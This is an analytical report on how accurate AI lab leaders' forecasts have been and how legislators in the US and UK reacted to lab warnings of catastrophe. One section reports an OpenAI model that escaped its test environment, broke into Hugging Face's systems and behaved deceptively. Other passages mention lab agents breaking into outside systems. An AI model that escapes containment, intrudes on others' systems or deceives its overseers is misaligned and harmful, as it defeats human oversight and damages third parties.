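The GitHub figure is from Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which describes how researchers trained a model to recognise AI-generated code in 30 million contributions. The figures for many companies come from DX, a firm that measures programmers' productivity, and are based on developers' own estimates. DX gives 34% for early 2026 in its *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* (2026) and 27.4% in its newsletter, *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026).

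When Amodei spoke, Anthropic had only just launched Claude Code, and Claude had written only a few per cent of the company's merged code, which is code that engineers have accepted into the shared codebase. He predicted that this share would reach 90% in half a year. After seven months it was about half, according to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which was a very large increase but clearly short of his prediction.

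Amodei defended his forecast in October 2025, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether Claude now wrote 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling dangerous AI, concluded in a post that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The post's author was less troubled by the forecast than by Amodei's failure to correct the record, because Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends on people trusting what it says about its models. The author takes that risk seriously, and sees a 20% chance of AI taking over the world within ten years.

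In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, the company published a measured figure of more than 80%. Amodei and Cherny both gave higher figures in offhand remarks than the more careful ones from Redwood Research and Anthropic.

Those who look beyond Anthropic don't agree either. jessicata marked the forecast false. She thought code merged at large technology companies was a fairer measure than all code written worldwide, and expected that AI had written less than 90% of it. John Gruber had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he wrote that AI might well produce 90% or more of the lines written each day. That total includes programs that nobody would have written without AI. Counting lines also favours AI because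 it writes longer code. DX found that the median change that programmers submit for review grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year. Anthropic admits that the eightfold increase in its engineers' output, also measured in lines, is "almost certainly an overstatement" of their real gain.

In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg made a more modest forecast, guessing that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI work within 12 to 18 months. AI was writing more than half the code at the average company in DX's sample after about 14 months, so he was probably right if Meta kept pace with the average. Meta pays for its AI out of advertising revenue, so its more modest forecast is consistent with the idea that needing capital encourages boldness, though this compares only two forecasts.

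### Two models that labs held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth of the full size, fearing that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. A month later it created a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion.

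OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. In August two recent Brown University graduates built and published their own copy of the full model, and in November OpenAI released the original, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had described the model's abilities accurately, but its warning about misuse was premature, since the harms it listed appeared several years later, with much stronger models.

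Amodei led research at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and seven years later his own company, Anthropic, did the same on a larger scale. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview showed "a leap" in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. It gave the model only to selected organisations, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could fix their systems first. Anthropic raised $65 billion about a month later.

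Outsiders could test the claim this time. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a similar result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos completed every step of one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had done so.

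Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did just as well as Mythos. Epoch AI traced part of this disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos. Testers had first measured an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Anthropic's programme received a much stronger one. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate GPT-5.5 from Mythos, since both scored near the maximum.

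Most of these tests measure exploitation, or turning a known weakness into a working attack. There is less evidence that Mythos is much better at finding weaknesses. Epoch AI found that the serious flaws reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the organisations had just received a great deal of free computing to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with as much computing. The best test of whether Mythos finds flaws that earlier models miss was curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already searched with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

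Epoch AI concluded that the claims about Mythos weren't just hype, and that the model probably helped people sort real flaws from false ones. Epoch was judging skills that a test can measure, whereas OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 was a guess about how people would behave. In June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had withheld that level of ability from general sale for two months, while OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine.

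### Who found what

On 17 October 2025 Kevin Weil, who was leading OpenAI's science team, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as "open" if he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Searching the literature that well is useful, but it is a different ability from solving open problems. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post.

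A year later OpenAI's claims about mathematics held up. On 6 October 2026 it published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems efficient algorithms cannot find even slightly better approximations than those already known. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. On 26 October OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November it disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about the shortest paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes.

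OpenAI produced versions of these proofs that a computer can check, so nobody has to rely on its word that the reasoning is correct. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had criticized the labs in September for treating famous problems as a contest, but they also accepted that AI can now solve major problems.

These results also show that a spectacular and true claim may do little for fundraising. OpenAI was trying to fill its private round, and in early November, a month after the first proof, it was still well short of its reduced target. Investors seem to have cared more about its stalled revenue.

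Checking a proof by computer doesn't establish who deserves credit for it. The five outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. Anthropic also faces a dispute over credit. In September 2026, it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

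Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company implied. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. If that is true, the finding didn't come from the team's conversations, but outsiders would still need to see the agents' instructions to know how much direction they received. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does. The announcement came a few weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, when a claim that its agents make discoveries on their own was worth more to it than a claim that they help biologists search.

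### Errors in the other direction

A few weeks after Weil's post, OpenAI predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The proofs of the following autumn were far more significant than "very small" and came about two years early. The company was as short of capital when it made the forecast as it had been before, so money alone can't explain why the forecast was too low. Weil's embarrassment may have made OpenAI more careful, or OpenAI may not have known how fast its models would improve.

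Other lab scientists have underestimated AI more plainly. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. In 2023 jessicata thought models might soon solve a puzzle that involved writing a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions, but would probably still fail at a similar task that people find easy. She later scored this prediction as false and said she had underestimated the models' progress.

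Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the labs, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks he had agreed with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. jessicata judged the prediction correct. Aidan McLau, an OpenAI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of the company's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The seven problems, each with a $1 million reward, include the Riemann hypothesis, so McLau was eleven months too early.

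Experts on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025 were wrong about the same problems in the opposite direction. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to do so by 2040, and this happened within a year. Most of the panel's forecasts also predicted far less progress than the lab leaders did, and on mathematics the lab leaders were closer.

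### How independent forecasters did

Nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of a complete set of lab leaders' forecasts with that of forecasts by people who have no stake in the outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy by type of forecaster as future work. The existing studies cover independent forecasters, who have mostly guessed too low.

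The largest test began in 2022, when the institute asked 169 people about risks to humanity and related trends. They were experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in prediction contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Four of these were about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress on these AI questions but overestimated it in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there was.

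One can compare the size of such mistakes by giving each forecast a penalty of −log₂(*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is zero for someone who was certain and right, and one bit for someone who gave the outcome 50%.

| Forecaster | What happened | Probability given to it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, as Redwood Research reads him | AI wrote less than 90% of Anthropic's code after six months | 35% | 1.5 bits |
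| Experts in 2022 | AI reached olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | AI reached olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Musk, if "for sure" means 99% | No superintelligence by the end of 2026 | 1% | 6.6 bits |

The last row assumes that nothing changes in December. On this measure, the superforecasters' mistake about the olympiad was much worse than Amodei's about code. The comparison isn't fair, because they were forecasting three years ahead and he was forecasting six months ahead, but it shows that cautious forecasts can be as wrong as bold ones.

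A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 gets closer to separating the labs' beliefs from their finances. Half the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. They thought much as many lab staff do, though most of them presumably had no large stake in a lab. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

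| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

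These forecasters overestimated scores on one of the five benchmarks, and they expected only about half the revenue that the labs were earning by the end of the year. Expecting AGI soon didn't lead them to exaggerate what models would score within a year, and participants who expected powerful machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. So when lab leaders' forecasts are far off, the cause is more likely to be the kind of claim they make, such as how quickly offices will change, than a general belief in fast progress.

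Independent experts' forecasts have been moving closer to the labs'. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. One question was about the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The best model at the time managed an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than four-fifths of the expected rise. The same experts put AGI at around 2050, using a strict definition and assuming that it comes this century.

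Lab leaders still expect AGI much sooner than forecasters do. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Musk's forecast as the end of 2026 and Hassabis's as about a 50% chance by 2030. It lists Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a very strong record, at about 28% by 2030. In February 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Hassabis doesn't need outside investors, so his early date must have a cause other than fundraising, such as better information or optimists being more likely to lead labs.

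### Why the famous cases mislead

The forecasts in the first table are a biased sample. People remember bold forecasts, and jessicata warns that those who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Suppose that twenty executives made honest forecasts that were right on average, with a typical error of two years. The earliest forecast would still be almost four years too early on average. Journalists would quote that one, and finding that it was wrong would show nothing about the other nineteen.

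Successful forecasts also attract less attention. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. By Anthropic's account, in spring 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks and Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Those figures are for a 50% success rate. By the stricter 80% standard he was wrong, but few people have argued about the forecast either way.

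A more reliable method is to write down every forecast in advance and grade them all. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor in AI companies, has done this since 2018. Of its 69 graded forecasts, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. No lab keeps a similar public record, so there is no way to tell whether Amodei's 90% was typical of his forecasts or the worst of them. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he was 70% or 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields would exist within two to four years.

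Timing also distorts the sample. After one year, a five-year forecast may have come true early but can't yet have failed, while a six-month forecast has already either come true or failed. Most known failures are therefore short forecasts, and long ones, such as the panel's 2040 date for a Millennium problem, look too cautious whenever a predicted event happens early.

A good record on near-term questions wouldn't settle the argument about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the long-run risks to humanity.

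## Whether the claims make policymakers more or less worried

Legislators have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows whose forecasts are right, and much of what they hear about it comes from companies that sell it. The labs' claims could make them more worried, because the people who build a technology presumably understand it best, or less worried, because a company raising money has reasons to exaggerate. The same warning could also alarm officials who trust the speaker and put off those who don't.

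Worry can also mean different things. An official may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without ranking that danger above inflation or war, or may rank it highly and still do nothing about it. Some officials act without believing the warning. Researchers therefore can't infer what a legislature will do from a poll about beliefs, or what a bill's sponsor believes from the bill.

### How a warning can backfire

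Distrusting a lab's warnings shouldn't by itself make an official less worried. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and also thinks that a lab would warn of one whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence either way, so the official's estimate should stay at 10%.

A lab's warning should lower an official's estimate of the danger only if the official thinks labs are more likely to issue warnings when there is no real danger than when there is. An official could reasonably think this, since tobacco companies played down a real danger and a company whose product could kill everyone might be expected to do the same. If the official thinks a lab would give a warning 60% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, hearing one should lower the estimate from 10% to about 8%.

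Another official might trust the lab's staff to know their own systems, and put the same chances at 80% and 20%. The warning should raise this official's estimate from 10% to about 31%. Both officials started with the same estimate, heard the same warning and reasoned correctly, yet they now disagree. If trust in AI companies differs between parties, a warning can make officials disagree along party lines.

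### Congress in September 2026

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Among them, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" into every AI system. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wanted a bipartisan committee devoted to AI, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

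Lab employees had warned of catastrophe before, but BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that this time the reaction was broader and included lawmakers who seldom take a strong line on AI. The timing suggests that the warnings raised concern, at least for a week.

But some of the activity had begun earlier. Lieu had already introduced his bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Reuters in July that he had been working on an AI bill "for quite a while". The labs' AI agents had also broken into outside systems that summer, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the day after Coxon resigned. A legislator who asked for new rules on 10 September may have been responding to any of these events.

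Lawmakers' priorities changed much less than their statements did. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections. Its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a bill about data centres, but Solender found no sign that he wanted wider rules for AI. Many Democrats talked about tackling the subject in 2027 if they won a majority. A few days later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

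One senior Democrat, who leads the party's members on a committee, said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would spare their staff from having to learn the subject.

### Senators who heard a sales pitch

Two weeks after Coxon resigned, a reporter asked Republican senators about the warnings (Raw Story, *'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that much of what he had heard looked like "rent-seeking", which means making money from favourable rules instead of better products. Rick Scott said companies used to ask him for regulation when he was governor of Florida because they wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina asked whether the labs were "generating their own demand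 for future security products". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence had already made the same argument as a reason for investors to see the danger as good news.

Scott also said that people with families shouldn't be building something that will kill those families. He was treating the labs' conduct as evidence that they don't believe their own warnings, since they would presumably stop building it if they were truly afraid of it. The labs usually answer that someone less careful would build it instead, but that persuades only listeners who already trust the labs to be careful.

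The remarks show that the three senators distrust the labs, but not that the warnings made them less worried, because nobody recorded how worried they were beforehand. Despite his distrust, Cruz was preparing a bill on "catastrophic risks" with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which he had mentioned two weeks earlier on the television programme *The View*. A senator can consistently think that the risks need a law and that the labs shouldn't design it.

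Some writers on the left distrust the labs too. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, rather than for safety reasons. They think Congress could use existing laws instead of panicking.

President Trump gave a different answer that month. He said that he wasn't worried about AI causing human extinction but about America losing the AI race, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). He nonetheless signed a set of voluntary safety commitments with the leading labs on 29 September. Several of the officials who acted that autumn had thus dismissed the warnings:

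| Official | On the warnings | On action |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz (Republican) | Suspects rent-seeking | Preparing a bill on catastrophic risks |
| Ted Budd (Republican) | Suspects the labs of creating demand for their own products | Opposes slowing down, but wants more engineering effort on safety |
| Unnamed committee leader (Democrat) | Thinks Coxon is wrong | Supports a special committee on AI |
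| President Trump (Republican) | Isn't worried about extinction | Signed voluntary commitments with the labs |

### Complaints about the messengers

Other officials objected that the warnings were frightening people. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter that Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, sent to Dario Amodei on 5 October. Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to put their savings into Anthropic while warning them that its product could lead to their extinction. He cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly", and noted that investors were discussing a valuation of almost $2 trillion. He also asked how the technology could defend Americans against the threats Amodei described.

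Moreno complained in the letter that warnings cause panic, which can happen only if people believe them. The letter is therefore weak evidence that listeners discount what the labs say, but it shows that a warning can lose a lab a senator's goodwill.

Three weeks later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported similar irritation in both parties. Lawmakers complained that executives switch between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, found it hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that billionaires can't be trusted with decisions about people's safety. Khanna's distrust of the executives is a reason to regulate them, while Cruz's is a reason to be suspicious of the regulation they ask for. An official can therefore doubt the executives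 and still become more worried about the technology.

Trump administration officials were unhappy that Amodei did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites when he attended the late September meeting with Trump. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and described them in a blog post on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished its reviews.

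The company had broadly opposed letting federal law override state AI laws, but it then proposed a safety bill that would do so. One of its policy officials later withdrew parts of the proposal. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them. Curi reports that the episode increased distrust in Washington. Regulators were also unsure whether the labs kept releasing important news on Friday nights and at weekends out of inexperience or to soften bad stories before their share sales. Officials who suspect the labs of softening bad stories will probably take the next warning less seriously, even if it is accurate.

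### Briefings in Westminster

The best record of what happens when someone explains extinction risk to legislators in person comes from Britain. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, began briefing members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures in late 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, who led the work, describes 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person and the rest with their staff.

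ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement, which opens with the claim that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the chief executives of leading AI companies have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority. Staff and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would support a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026. García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties, and thought that a lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science or work on environmental problems, mattered more.

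Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, later evaluated the campaign. The evaluation, which lgonza co-wrote, declares the conflict of interest: some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on the draft. By May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, and about 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the cause signed after a meeting. The evaluators compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest in recent British politics. That judgement depends on whom one counts:

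| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI | 125 members of all chambers | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |

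The Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which was very easy for an MP to sign. It also had several times as many people working on Parliament as ControlAI, which had three. The older campaigns also dealt with subjects every politician already knew. ControlAI's result is impressive for such a small team, but its pace among MPs alone was less than half that of the People's Pledge.

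The number of signatures shows that people can warn of extinction without destroying their credibility, but not how much anyone's beliefs changed. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who don't, and nobody asked them for their estimates of the risk before and after the meeting. García Martínez also gives some of the credit to deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

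The campaign is also an indirect test of the labs' warnings. ControlAI quotes the labs' chief executives but doesn't sell AI, so parliamentarians heard the warnings from a group with a different interest in the outcome. García Martínez, who thinks that in Parliament "confidence is cheap and often suspect", advises campaigners to say how sure they are of each claim.

Politicians have done slightly more than give their signatures. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the evaluation came out in May.

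Ministers hear mostly from the industry. The evaluators found 530 documented ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other industry representatives between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They accept that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The count does not show whether the companies used those meetings to warn or to reassure.

### What officials tell researchers

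Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked the same questions of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. The share who wanted government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

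The heads of the leading labs signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, during the second survey, but ChatGPT had come out six months earlier and AI was already a common topic. The survey can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. It does show that Republican officials can move towards regulation quickly. Democrats and Republicans expected much the same effects from AI but disagreed more about policy, so a warning that changed both parties' beliefs equally might still lead them to support different laws.

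National security officials gave more detailed answers in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks, paid each respondent $150, and received answers from 111, of whom 87% had served in the US government. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, funded the work. People who already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

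The median respondent estimated a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey, misreports the median estimate as 33% of respondents expecting a loss of control.

Respondents were much less worried about extinction. Most put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%, while Evan Hubinger at Anthropic puts it above 10% within ten years. Among respondents, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to national security, and 39% chose people gradually giving up control to AI. These officials seem to share the labs' concern about control but not the most extreme warnings.

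Only 56 of the survey's 111 respondents gave usable answers about both the risk of an AI catastrophe and the level of risk society should accept. The survey's most quoted result is that 61% of those 56, about 34 people, put the risk at or above the level they thought acceptable. That includes 16% who chose the same range for both answers, leaving 45% who clearly thought the risk was too high.

Many respondents distrusted the companies. In written comments, they said the government depends on suppliers because it can't test AI systems itself. One called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another complained that companies say everything is possible while their models "fail drastically" in national security work. A third expected companies to keep changing the definition of AGI "to create hype for investment". Others thought the government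 underestimates how fast AI is improving.

The comments don't come with counts, so we can't tell how common each view was. They do show that worry about AI and distrust of the people selling it can exist in the same community, and perhaps in the same person. An official who can't test a claim has to rely on the speaker's reputation, so independent government testing would make the labs' financial interests matter less.

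*What Washington Says About AGI*, an online post from before the September warnings, is a rougher study of Congress itself. It used Anthropic's Claude to search for every member's public statements on AI and an OpenAI model to score them. It found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and only about 20 members who took AGI seriously. The scores are noisy, and politicians don't always say what they believe or vote the way they talk.

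The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously, ten of them Republicans. Six of those ten talk mainly about losing a race with China, compared with one of the eleven Democrats and independents. So a claim that very powerful AI is coming soon can convince two politicians equally but worry them about different things, leading one to want to restrain the labs and the other to want them to go faster. Trump's remark about losing the race fits the second reaction, which would also suit a lab seeking government contracts and few restrictions.

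The list also gives some idea of how many new people the September warnings reached. Luna and Gallego were not on it. Lieu, Moran and Sanders already were, so their proposals don't show a change of mind.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. The model had also behaved deceptively. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute soon reported incidents of their own. Officials responded quickly. Two members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

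The political research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk that summer. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the firm tested separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in two rounds.

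In the first round in late July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals then took the catastrophic risks seriously, and Engagious concluded that a real example of harm was needed to make them plausible.

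This is the closest thing to direct evidence that the labs' leaders split their listeners by party, but it is weak. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It doesn't report how many people took part or who paid for the research, and it was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. A proper test would have given some participants the executives' warnings and others the incident on the same day, with everything else unchanged.

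The difference between the two messages makes sense, though. A warning about the future depends on trust in the speaker, but the break-in had a victim other than OpenAI, and Hugging Face had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own security failure. An incident also gives officials something to do, because an attorney general can ask for records of an event on a particular date but not of a forecast.

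Engagious also found that participants supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they didn't need to believe the labs' warnings to support action. When the firm tried an optimistic script about AI's benefits for health, food and the economy, participants doubted many of its claims. People may therefore disbelieve the labs' claims about prosperity as they do their warnings of catastrophe.

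### Extinction at the bottom of the list

Politicians also respond to what voters care about, and voters don't care most about extinction. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 American adults, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered fifteen questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This made participants choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them call every one very important.

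Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did better with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand rules for AI, and several are themselves worried about extinction, so they might have preferred a different result. But the method measures only how persuasive the 18 messages were relative to each other, so all of them could have been persuasive, or none. It also provides little evidence of what people believe, since someone may think extinction is possible and still find a message about their child's safety more compelling.

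Other polls suggest that people commonly worry about AI but give it low priority. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In the distraction experiments, headlines about extinction made readers think AI a little more capable of catastrophe. Warnings may therefore strengthen people's belief in the risk without making it much more of a priority for them.

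The paper offers psychological explanations, such as people's wish to avoid thinking about death, but its message test can't show whether they are right. Distrust of the speaker is another possible explanation. In the five-country survey, 42% thought that AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Legislators who hear more from voters about jobs than about extinction may give extinction little time even if they believe Coxon.

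### An experiment on the speaker's interest

None of this isolates how a lab's need for money affects the way officials interpret its warnings. No published experiment appears to have given officials the same warning from speakers with different financial interests.

Some related studies don't isolate the effect of the speaker's financial interests. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave members of the public different reading packets, including one of "Doomsday" articles, and compared their views before and after. It varied the content but did not test whether the speaker mattered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who has no AI to sell, but had no second speaker for comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned AI experts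 one of four texts, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund that bets on AI. The texts differed in so many ways that any difference in the results can't be attributed to the writers' interests.

The 2023 statement on extinction would suit an experiment because lab executives and independent academics signed the same sentence. A researcher could show it to officials, truthfully telling one group that Amodei signed it and another that Yoshua Bengio did. A third group would be told that Amodei signed it and reminded that he owns a large stake in Anthropic. Comparing the two Amodei groups would show the effect of mentioning his financial interest, since his fame and expertise would be the same in both.

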